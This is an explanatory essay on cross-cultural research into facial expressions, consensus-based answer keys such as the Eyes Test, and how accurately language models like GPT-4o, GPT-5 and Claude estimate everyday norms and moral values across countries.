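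Replacing the emotion labels with numbers shows how much of the main finding depends on the raters' beliefs. Suppose "triumph" becomes expression 16. The network applies the same rule to faces in Nairobi and Osaka, so if it detected "triumph" at sports events in both cities, it will still detect expression 16 there. The raters' beliefs determined the expression's label, but they can't have made people in both cities produce it at sports events.

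So the objection mostly leaves intact the finding that people around the world make similar facial movements in similar situations. It challenges the claim that these movements mean the same thing everywhere, because the word "triumphant," used to describe the people at the sports event, came from the raters in India.

The raters could also see the scene around each face, because the researchers drew a box around the face without hiding the rest of the clip. A rater might have chosen "triumph" because the clip showed a stadium. The label would then partly mean "the face people make in stadiums", and finding it at sports events would be weak evidence about triumph. It would still be evidence about faces, as long as the network relied on the face and not on a helmet or stadium lights.

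The recurrence still depends partly on the raters. Suppose they used "amusement" for both a polite smile and a hearty laugh, and people in one region smile politely at practical jokes while people in another laugh heartily. The network would label both responses "amusement", and a real difference would disappear. It would also miss any expression the list had no word for. The 70% is the share preserved among the distinctions these raters made with these words. Poor labels could hide similarities as easily as differences, so it's hard to know whether that figure is too high or too low.

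Cowen accepted much of this. He told Scientific American that the study didn't claim to infer what anyone was feeling, and that the same expression at a sports event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. His co-author Dacher Keltner went further in the university's announcement, saying the result supported Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in our faces is universal.

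Recurrence alone doesn't establish Keltner's claim, because people who feel the same emotion often make different faces. Barrett writes that people in urban cultures scowl only about 35% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 photographs of actors, each playing out a detailed scenario such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. They had people rate which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, then compared the actors' faces. Only fear, happiness and surprise had a recognisable expression that appeared with even moderate reliability.

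This is consistent with the study of 6 million videos. An expression can be twice as common at sports events as elsewhere, in every region of the world, and still be rare at sports events. A consistent link across millions of videos may therefore be weak evidence about any particular face.

Cultures can also differ on what a face means. Barrett's example is a wide-eyed, gasping face, which many Westerners see as fear but which is a symbol of aggression in Melanesian culture. A network that learned from Western raters would presumably label that expression as fear on a Melanesian face. Running the network on more videos would not reveal the mistake, because only asking Melanesians can do that.

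### The same expressions in six countries

Cowen and Keltner later joined a study that did ask people in other countries. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, recruited 5,833 people in the United States, China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa and Venezuela. The researchers criticised earlier expression-reading algorithms, including the one used to analyse the 6 million videos, because all the raters who supplied the training data came from one culture.

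Participants looked at photographs from a set of 4,659 and copied the facial expressions in front of their webcams, producing 423,193 copies. They also rated what the person in each photograph was feeling, choosing from 48 emotions and mental states and giving each one they chose an intensity score of up to 100. They gave these ratings in English, Chinese, Amharic or Spanish, depending on the country. Another 7,957 people then rated copies made by people in their own country.

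The copying was meant to separate a facial movement from everything around it. If the original photograph shows an old man at a funeral, raters might choose "sadness" because of the funeral. When a young woman in Caracas copies his expression at her desk, the new photograph shows the expression without the old man or the funeral. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the ratings of each original photograph from the copies alone, so it had to rely on the movement.

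They also had the network predict each country's ratings separately. With 48 terms and six countries, it made 288 predictions per face, and nothing required it to match the Spanish word for anger to the same faces as the English one. If Venezuelans used their word for joy for faces that Americans called sad, the network could learn that. The researchers then tested it on the original photographs, which weren't in its training data, and found 28 patterns of facial movement that had a reliable meaning in at least one country.

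| Number of patterns | How their meanings compared |
|---|---|
| 12 | The same emotion word, in translation, in all six countries |
| 4 | Very similar words, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others |
| 5 | Consistent everywhere, but not statistically significant in Ethiopia |
| 3 | Subtle differences |
| 4 | Stronger differences |

Brooks and colleagues counted the first 21 as highly universal. The 12 with a direct translation in every country included anger, fear, joy, pain and sadness. One subtle difference was that people in three countries associated an expression with awkwardness, while Ethiopians associated it with determination and Venezuelans with craving.

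The meanings of the 28 patterns were 63% preserved across the six countries, which means that the six-country average explained 63% of the variation in each country's word associations. The other 37% includes cultural differences, imperfect translations and sampling error, which Brooks and colleagues couldn't separate. Sampling error may matter most for Ethiopia, where only 149 people did the copying and 78 did the later ratings.

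The study also shows where Barrett was right to worry about the earlier labels. Brooks and colleagues report that their 21 widely shared patterns cover 13 of the 16 expressions in the study of 6 million videos. Judging by the names, the other three are amusement, awe and contempt. So most of the Indian raters' labels would probably have done reasonably well in the other five countries. But the university's announcement gave "awe" at fireworks as one example, and that label may not mean the same thing in every country. The closest Amharic term for awe is also close to the English word "surprise", and Ethiopians used it for an expression that people elsewhere associated with negative surprise.

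Changing the raters therefore answers much of the objection, but not the part about word lists, because participants still had to choose from 48 terms. The participants also all had webcams and took part in online studies, so they may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours. And the study measured what faces convey to others, which can differ from what the person is feeling; raters in all six countries might agree that Serena Williams looked terrified even if she felt something else.

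### An answer key made by agreement

Raters supplied the machine's training examples in the video study and the correct answers in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, usually called the Eyes Test.

The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues published the standard version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test in 2001, and researchers have used it widely to study autism and other conditions. It has 36 black-and-white magazine photographs, cropped to show only the area around the eyes. For each one, you choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. People taking the test are warned that more than one word may seem to fit, according to the original instructions quoted in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*. The paper gives the normal range as 26 to 30 correct answers and a score below 22 as a sign of significant impairment.

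Since the photographs came from magazines, the researchers couldn't ask the people in them what they had been feeling. *Attachment and Mentalizing Abilities in Patients with Inflammatory Bowel Disease* explains that an independent panel of judges instead took the test and reached a consensus on the correct answers. A high score therefore means agreement with that consensus. Like cultural consensus theory, the test treats agreement as knowledge, but it uses one fixed answer key for everyone.

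Cross-cultural research on the Eyes Test hasn't settled whether the test's answer key works everywhere. The largest study, *Sex and age differences in "theory of mind" across 57 countries*, had 312,739 participants and found that women scored higher than men on average across the 57 countries. But it was designed to examine sex and age differences rather than the key, and everyone took the test in English, which excluded most of the people for whom the key is most doubtful.

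Translated versions exist too. Lee, Nam and Hur (2020), in *Development and validation of the Korean version*, gave one to 200 young adults and found that their scores stayed about the same over four weeks. This would also happen if Koreans consistently read some of the photographs differently from the original judges.

The review *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asian cultures often score significantly lower than Westerners at recognising standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust. They may be reading these faces badly, or the "standard" expressions may not be the ones they use.

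The photographs were also all of white people. Laura Germine, who helped develop an alternative, says in Wellesley College's *An accurate and inclusive test of mindreading* that many participants from communities of colour found the test offensive as a measure of their social abilities. *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version with simpler vocabulary and 37 colour photographs of a more diverse group of people. Its answer key also has a firmer basis, because the correct word is the mental state that the person photographed was posing.

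### Agreeing with the crowd

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, gave both tests to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They ran each test 100 times and compared its scores with those of 17,680 people on the original and 9,295 on the multiracial version. They also grouped people at random and scored each group's most popular answer for every photograph, then did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o.

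| | Original Eyes Test | Multiracial version |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71% | 62% |
| Five people voting | 93% | 83% |
| Ninety people voting | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, average run | 90% | 83% |
| Ninety runs of GPT-4o voting | 93% | 82% |

GPT-4o easily beat the average person on both tests, but it did no better than five people voting. On the original test, the most popular answer in a large enough group is always correct, as you'd expect if the answer key is itself a consensus.

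This changes what it means to score above the human average. Suppose that on every photograph, 71% of people choose the word in the key. The average person then gets 71%, and a machine that always picks the most popular word gets 100%. The machine only has to lack the individual quirks that make each person sometimes disagree with the majority; it doesn't need any information about eyes that people lack. The models that beat individual Americans at estimating American norms had a similar advantage.

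The multiracial version is a harder test of the crowd because its answer key records what each person was posing. Even groups of 90 people scored no higher than about 92%, so on roughly three of the 37 photographs the most popular answer was usually wrong. Either the people photographed didn't convey what they meant to, or most raters misread them in the same way. On the original test, a shared misreading could have been recorded as the correct answer.

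Voting improved people's results far more than GPT-4o's. People tend to make different mistakes, which cancel out. GPT-4o tends to repeat its mistakes, so running it 90 times is more like asking one rater 90 times than asking 90 raters.

A consensus key causes more trouble when people in another country take the test. Suppose 71% of them choose the word in the key for 30 of the 36 photographs, but only 15% choose it for the other six, because they read those faces differently from the original judges. Their average score is about 22 out of 36, at the edge of "significant impairment", even if they read one another perfectly well. In the country the key came from, the average is nearly 26. A machine that always gives the answer in the key scores 36 and looks far better at reading minds than the people in either country, although most people in the second country would reject its answer on six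 of the photographs.

### Changing the faces and changing the raters

GPT-4o could also have learned the answers to the original test. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* that the test has more than 8,000 citations, so its photographs and answers may have been in the training data. The multiracial version first appeared online in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The model still beat people on that version, so it can't have relied only on memorised answers.

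Turning the photographs upside down had a much bigger effect. People's accuracy on the original test fell by about 15%, while GPT-4o's fell by more than 50%. On the multiracial version, people still did better than guessing, but GPT-4o did worse than guessing. It often called inverted threatening eyes "scared", which was the mistake people were least likely to make. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the model had seen far fewer inverted faces in training. Reading upside-down faces has little practical use for a chatbot, but the result clearly shows that a model can match people closely under one condition and fail in a way people don't under another.

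In Strachan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was also more accurate with white faces than with non-white ones, while the human participants showed no significant difference. But according to OwnYourAI's summary of *Evaluation of cross-ethnic emotion recognition capabilities in multimodal large language models*, GPT-4o did about equally well with white, Black and Korean faces in another test, and scored above the human average. That summary is a company's account of someone else's research, so it deserves less weight than the Strachan study's own data.

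Both studies varied whose faces the model was shown. This matters if you want the model to work for everyone, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict how people in different cultures read a face. Strachan and colleagues' participants, for example, were all native English speakers. A model could interpret photos of Korean eyes exactly as Americans do and still be wrong about how Koreans interpret them.

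To find that out, researchers would have to keep the photographs the same and change the raters. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* comes close to this design. It showed 72 pairs of eyes, half Caucasian and half Asian, to participants in Germany and China, with the answer choices in their own language. The test measured how well people recognise emotions, so each photograph had one correct word. But researchers could use the same kind of data to find each country's most popular word for each photograph, select the photographs where these words differ, and ask a model to predict both words.

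## Everyday behaviour judged by Americans

Researchers have studied manners more systematically than faces. A group based in Sweden tested language models on how Americans judge everyday behaviour, then on how people in 90 societies do. Both tests included GPT-5.

The American scenarios build on a 1974 study in which the psychologists Price and Bouffard had students keep a diary for a day and picked out 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and belching. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, kept all of these except sleeping, because other rules arguably apply to unconscious people. They took five more from another study and thought up the rest with two research assistants, for a total of 37. A behaviour qualified if some people do it regularly, most people could do it, and it is possible almost anywhere. On the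 scale from 0 to 9, Americans gave fighting the lowest average rating, 0.71, while eating got 5.95 and waving to a friend 7.11.

Strimling and colleagues used these ratings to test four models. For each of the 555 scenarios, they asked each model five times for the average American rating and took the mean of its replies.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | The same, with rounded estimates |
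|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column shows the results with the models' estimates rounded, because people could answer only in whole numbers while the models could use decimals. Rounding made little difference. The models' estimates also tracked the ratings closely, with an R² between 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.91 for GPT-5.

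Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly gave the same few numbers, such as 2.35 and 7.85. It still outperformed 98% of the participants, which suggests that outperforming them wasn't very difficult.

### One person against the average

Part of the reason is that the models estimated the average while each participant gave their own opinion. To see why this helps a model, suppose three people rate three scenarios, and a model estimates the three averages:

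| | Phone call on a bus | Laughing in an elevator | Eating in class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's rating | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Eli's rating | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Faye's rating | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1.33 |
| Average rating | 4 | 6 | 5 | |
| Model's estimate | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1.00 |

The model beats all three people, even though it is wrong about every scenario and each person is exactly right about one. Dana loses because she dislikes phone calls on buses more than the others do and minds eating in class less. She may know what the others think, and might have got all three averages right if someone had asked her to estimate them.

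This handicap was large in the real study. The average ratings had a median standard error of 0.32, which, with about 40 ratings per scenario, implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a typical rating was about 1.6 points from the average. GPT-4.5 would still have beaten the typical participant if its errors had been twice as large.

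Strimling and colleagues knew that the tasks differed and defended the comparison. They argued that a person who rates how appropriate something is mostly reports what their society accepts, so each rating is already an estimate of the shared norm. The argument has some merit, since judging something appropriate is different from personally not minding it. But nobody told the participants to estimate the average rating, and a person who thinks most people are too strict about eating in class was free to rate it a 9.

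The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, thought the test was biased the other way, in favour of humans, because the right answer is defined by what humans typically say. This does favour the participants as a group, since their average has an error of zero by definition, but it gives any one of them very little advantage, as Dana's case shows.

The follow-up in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* gave people the same task as the models. Its six LLMs still beat the average person, so the mismatch between the tasks can't account for their whole lead.

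The people in this follow-up often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the researchers had asked them for a population average. An average of 40 ratings is rarely near 0 or 9, because there are almost always a few people who disagree. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from giving answers in the range where averages usually fall, and not from better information about manners.

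A model that can predict norms won't necessarily follow them. Häggström criticises a blog post by three of the researchers for blurring this distinction. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on imperial China's examinations, which promoted people who could write convincing essays about Confucian ethics, whether or not they lived by it.

### Mistakes the models share

The models were accurate overall, but their estimates for some scenarios were far off, often in the same direction. This table shows each model's estimate minus the American average.

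| Scenario | American average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

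Strimling and colleagues suggest a different reason for each of the first three. Three of the models may have treated reading during a service as private reading, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. Films and novels often show couples kissing in cinemas but seldom mention the people sitting behind them. "Mumbling" usually sounds like a criticism, but in a cinema it's the most considerate way to talk.

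These explanations are guesses, as the researchers acknowledge, and they point to different problems. If the models misread "reading in church", they may still be able to predict what Americans think of reading a hymn book or a novel there. Rewording the scenario to specify the book would test this. The explanation for kissing is more worrying for anyone who uses a model to predict opinion. It implies that the models' predictions reflect what Americans write about rather than what they accept, so a model's cultural prior could be wrong even about the culture it came from.

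Newer models don't always repeat the older ones' mistakes. GPT-5 rated reading in church too high, while older models had rated it too low, and the other models didn't make GPT-4.5's worst error, which was about waving to a friend. Still, on the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, the other three models erred in the same direction in 24 of 30 cases.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from .29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to .60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The errors of the two OpenAI models correlated at .48, less than GPT-4.5's errors correlated with those of either Google's or Anthropic's model. If the errors came mainly from how each company trains its models, you would expect the two OpenAI models to have the most similar errors. The pattern fits better with a source that all three companies share, and the obvious candidate is the public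 text their models all learn from.

The models' errors could also correlate for more mundane reasons. All four models received the same prompt, so any ambiguity in it could cause similar errors in all of them. The researchers also compared every model with the same 40 or so people per scenario. If those people happened to be unusually strict about kissing, every model would seem too lenient about it. But with a standard error of 0.32 and model errors of the size reported, this sampling effect would produce a correlation of only about .1.

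Shared errors limit how much you can gain by asking several models. Suppose N predictors make errors of the same typical size, any two predictors' errors have a correlation of r, and none of them is too high or too low overall. Averaging their predictions then multiplies the typical error by

√(r + (1 − r) / N)

If people's errors are independent, r is 0, so averaging four people halves the error of one, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. The six pairwise correlations between the four models' errors average .49. Averaging the four models would therefore leave about 79% of a single model's error, and averaging any number of similar models would leave at least 70%.

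The follow-up found that individual people made much worse estimates than the LLMs. But people's errors differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy, while averaging the LLMs' estimates helped little. Combining estimates from people and LLMs worked substantially better than using either alone, because people and LLMs made different mistakes.

Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found in *Wisdom from Diversity* that majority voting raised accuracy from 55% to 61% for people and from 61% to 65% for LLMs. A simple average of people and LLMs had an accuracy between those of the two groups, and the mixture beat strong LLMs only when the researchers selected which LLMs to include.

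Under cultural consensus theory, four models that all rate kissing at the movies as acceptable provide much weaker evidence than four strangers who agree, because the models' answers are less independent. The same problem arises when one model grades another's answers.

### The same manners in 90 societies

Strimling and colleagues warned that models might do worse in societies culturally distant from the United States. The data to test this came from the 90-society survey in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, in which people rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

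Some of the researchers had expected large cultural differences, and *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* describes their "genuine surprise" at the results. Ratings of different behaviours within one society varied much more than ratings of one behaviour across societies. The researchers write that a behaviour considered inappropriate in rural Bangladesh was typically also considered inappropriate in urban Australia. That comparison goes somewhat beyond the data, because most of the participants who gave their status were students, and their average age was 27.

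People also largely agreed about why someone might object to a behaviour. The researchers split the societies in half by their moral values and asked people in each half whether a behaviour's main problem was being vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Across the 150 scenarios, the two halves' answers correlated at .96 for vulgarity, .92 for inconsiderateness and .88 for senselessness. These figures compare averages over dozens of societies, so two individual countries could agree much less.

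In the American study, Eriksson and colleagues found that people tend to disapprove of behaviours that are loud, aggressive or take up space. They argue that such behaviours annoy any bystander through the senses. This is a plausible reason for so much agreement, because someone who knows little about a country could still guess that people there dislike shouting in libraries.

The choice of behaviours probably also matters. The survey covered things that anyone can do almost anywhere, which leaves out much of what foreigners get wrong, such as food taboos or how to greet someone's grandmother. It also left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, and the answers to those questions might have differed most from American ones. So the survey is good evidence of agreement about laughing, eating and reading newspapers, but weaker evidence of agreement about manners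 in general.

The differences the study did find between societies were related to what the researchers call individualistic morality, which they measured with dilemmas such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's family. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden and explained 57% of the variation in how permissive societies were overall. More individualistic societies were particularly tolerant of vulgar behaviour but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. An American who moves to a less individualistic society should therefore expect people to mind swearing more but to be less strict about some behaviour that disturbs others.

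### How far the American answer would get you

The published summary figures allow a rough estimate of how well the average American ratings from this survey would predict the ratings in each of the other societies.

Eriksson and colleagues tested four LLMs on the survey. Each model's estimates for a scenario had a standard deviation across societies of 0.25 to 0.29 points on average, which was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. The surveyed averages must therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen societies differ by about 0.7 points (1.13 standard deviations) on a typical scenario. Using the American answer to predict another society's would therefore miss by about 0.7 points if the United States is a typical society, closer to 0.5 if American norms are near the world average, and more than 0.7 if they are unusual.

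| Prediction for each society | Average error on the 5-point range |
|---|---|
| One other society's survey answers (rough estimate) | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 |

Copying the American answers would do about as well as the best model and probably better than the other three. The comparison slightly favours copying, which uses real survey results, while the models had to estimate everything. Much of the models' error was also unrelated to cultural differences. All four rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. They also exaggerated the contrast between good and bad behaviour, with ratings spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as those in the survey.

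Correlation ignores both of these faults, so it is a fairer measure of the models. To estimate the correlation for the American answer, you also need to know how much ratings vary within a society. You can calculate this from a model's errors, correlation and spread, and all four models give a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across the 150 scenarios.

Squaring the two standard deviations gives a variance of about 1.2 within a society, of which at most 0.36 is specific to that society. So at least 70% of the variation within a typical society follows a pattern that societies share, and two societies' ratings should correlate at about .7 or higher. Worldwide averages should correlate with a typical society's ratings at about .84 (the square root of .7) or higher, because averaging removes what is specific to each society.

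The models adjusted their answers to each society, though not very accurately. Their correlations within societies were .83 to .87, roughly the level they could have reached by giving the worldwide average for each scenario, whatever the society.

### GPT-5 at home and abroad

Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the uneven comparison between models and individual people. GPT-5 had beaten 99% of the Americans in the earlier study, but across the 90 societies it beat an average of 55% of respondents. GPT-5.4 beat 46%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 82%.

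Cultural distance can't explain the whole drop. The United States was one of the 90 societies, and GPT-5 beat at most 94% of respondents in any of them, so it must have done worse against Americans too. The second survey also had different scenarios, a shorter scale and mostly student participants, but these changes don't explain why GPT-5's results varied so much between societies. In the society where it did worst, it beat only 5% of people, even though it had the advantage of estimating the average while they gave their own views.

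The models' estimates were for each country's general population, while the survey respondents were mostly students. To check whether this mismatch affected the results, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its estimates with students' answers in 54 societies. The correlation across societies rose only from .28 to .30.

The models' knowledge of cultural differences was very uneven. GPT-5's estimates of which societies were more accepting correlated .62 with the survey for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .12 for using a mobile phone and .07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that people called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about such differences. For example, travel guides cover kissing in public, but probably not how people in Peru feel about talking on a bus. The results are what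 you would expect if the models had mostly memorised well-known differences, but it's hard to rule out other explanations with only 15 behaviours.

Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a more demanding test. People in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain differences in their answers. The researchers measured how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries each model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 none. The results ranged from −.02 to .10 for questions asked in English and from −.19 to .06 for questions asked in Arabic. The models may reflect Arab norms in general to some extent, but these results give no sign that they can predict how the two countries differ.

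Eriksson and colleagues found that the models' predictions matched Western ratings more closely overall, but were no better at capturing how Western societies differ from the worldwide average. The regional results are therefore not a simple case of Western bias. Correlations within societies averaged .86 to .91 in the West, depending on the model, and .76 to .79 in Africa. However, the models reproduced only 18% to 29% of Western societies' departures from the worldwide average, compared with 26% to 44% in Asia.

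Some of the Western advantage may come from the raters' answers. Models made smaller errors in more developed societies, but those societies also tended to have more typical norms and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these two properties, the link between development and accuracy mostly disappeared, and for some models it disappeared entirely.

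## Moral values in 48 countries

In 2023, Atari and colleagues treated one of OpenAI's GPT models as if it were another country in the World Values Survey. They collected 1,000 answers from the model to each question, about as many as the survey collects in a country, and compared its averages on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

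This was the study in which the resemblance faded with cultural distance from the United States (r = −.70). The distances came from earlier work by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, who had borrowed a statistic from genetics called the fixation index. It is the share of the variation in two countries' answers that lies between the countries instead of within them:

F = (total variance − average variance within the countries) / total variance

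Suppose 80% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share saying yes times the share saying no, so it is 0.16 in the first country and 0.24 in the second, or 0.20 on average. In the two countries together, 60% say yes, for a total variance of 0.24. F is therefore (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.24, or about 0.17. It ranges from 0, when the same share says yes in both countries, to 1, when everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no.

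Muthukrishna and colleagues used earlier rounds of the World Values Survey to calculate each country's distance from the United States, so both variables in the correlation come from the same survey. An average American who filled in the questionnaire would produce much the same pattern, because the index measures how differently each country's people answer from Americans. The correlation is good evidence that the model had an American-like default. The resemblance also rose with a country's income per person (r = .85) and internet use (r = .69), which don't depend on the survey.

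This default isn't peculiar to American companies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist in Chinese models too.

But a model's own answers don't show how well it can predict other people's. A Swedish sociologist may think divorce is always justifiable and also know what share of Pakistanis disagree. Atari and colleagues came closer to testing this ability when they asked the model to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, while people elsewhere more often name family ties and social roles. The model mostly gave personal traits, although most people in the world don't live in WEIRD societies. However, the prompt was in English and didn't specify a country, so it was unclear which population's average person the model should describe.

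### Estimates for the average person

Atari then worked with Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa and Jesse Graham on a test that did name the country. Their paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. It compares models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries to a questionnaire about six moral values. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes them:

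| Value | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Care | Compassion |
| Equality | Treating people equally |
| Proportionality | Rewarding people according to merit |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's group |
| Authority | Deference to leaders and traditions |
| Purity | Sanctity and avoiding degradation |

People rated each statement from 1 to 5, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They repeated every question ten times and ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

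For each country, the researchers combined the six errors into one number, the Euclidean distance, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. A model that is off by half a point on all six values has a distance of √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.2, whether it is too low on all six or too high on three and too low on the others.

The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a map of GPT-4o's errors, which shows that the model was more accurate about overall moral concern in Western countries.

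The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in the West, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones.

The researchers thought the model might have picked up these errors from the people whose writing it learned from, since people often credit groups like their own with more good qualities than they have and other groups with fewer. A model that gave the American answer for everyone wouldn't make these errors, because it would at least be right about Americans.

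These errors could also arise because a model gives similar estimates for different countries. Suppose Canadians average 3.2 on some value and Nigerians 4.2, and a model with little information about either group estimates 3.7 for both. Its estimate is too high for Canada and too low for Nigeria, although it treated them identically. Models also understated differences between countries in the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, so this explanation is realistic.

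You can separate the two explanations by comparing the model's estimates for different countries with each other instead of with the survey. A model biased in favor of Canadians should rate them above Nigerians, while one that keeps its estimates close to the world average should rate the two about the same. But staying close to the average can't explain all the errors. If the models had guessed the world average for each value, their purity estimates would have been too high in about as many countries as too low, but they were too low in most countries.

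Atari suspects that the errors come from cultural bias in the training text and from the later training that makes chatbots polite and inoffensive. The study doesn't separate the two causes. He also points out that people are bad at this task. Liberals and conservatives, for example, misjudge each other's moral values. So the models' errors don't show that an American guessing Moroccans' values would do better.

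### Could the survey be wrong?

The participants answered online, and Dolan notes that they may be more educated or more globally connected than their compatriots. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for that. This probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. If Moroccans who take online surveys resemble Westerners more than other Moroccans do, a model with a Western default should predict their answers more accurately. But the models could look less accurate than they are if people who volunteer for a questionnaire about morality care unusually strongly about it.

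Differences in how people use rating scales are a bigger worry. Suppose Nigerians and Canadians feel equally strongly about something, but Nigerians are more willing to choose a 5. A model could represent both countries' moral views perfectly and still underestimate Nigerian ratings by half a point on every value. Cronbach called this an elevation error, and it alone would give the model a Euclidean distance of 1.2.

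This objection applies most to the finding about overall moral concern, because a habit of choosing high numbers raises that total. It applies less to the finding about particular values, since a habit that raises every rating equally can't make a model too high on care and too low on purity in the same country. Subtracting each country's average across the six values would remove most of the problem, and you could then check whether the model gets the remaining pattern wrong.

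The questionnaire may also measure different things in different countries. A statement about purity might make people think of sex in one country and food in another. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, an older version of the moral foundations questionnaire, with five values, didn't show its expected structure in a study of 27 countries. A 2023 version with six values worked better, which is reassuring, but that result covers 19 countries, well short of 48.

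This objection has limited force because the models' task was to predict people's ratings of specific statements. If a model predicts that Egyptians will give a statement a 3 and they give it a 4, the prediction is wrong whatever the statement measures. The objection does make it doubtful that such errors show the models misunderstand Egyptian morality. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with a different questionnaire, using data from 63 countries and 29 languages. That questionnaire treats morality as a set of ways of cooperating, such as helping family and returning favours. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one set of statements, though people may bring the same rating habits to both questionnaires.

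### Asking in the local language

A model that learned about Moroccans mainly from English text might draw on text that Moroccans wrote if it is asked in Arabic. The researchers tested this with new data from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, questioning both the people and the models in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

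Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini for its own view on 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, in the languages used for the survey interviews. The questions included whether divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, and the model answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For countries with several languages, the researchers averaged the model's answers, weighting each language by the number of people who had answered the survey in it.

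The model's answers varied by language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated the differences between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries, especially on questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the answers in all languages clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these errors. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these things, so a model that stays in their range should be too permissive elsewhere.

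Western bias doesn't explain all of the model's answers. Its answers on tax cheating and bribery were harsher than people's in almost every country. Its answers on political violence, which people in nearly every country reject, varied more between countries than people's did.

The method itself causes part of the loss of diversity. Vicario and colleagues changed the language without naming the country, so all the countries where the survey used only Spanish, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia, got the same model answers. The results therefore can't show whether the model could predict how Chileans differ from Colombians.

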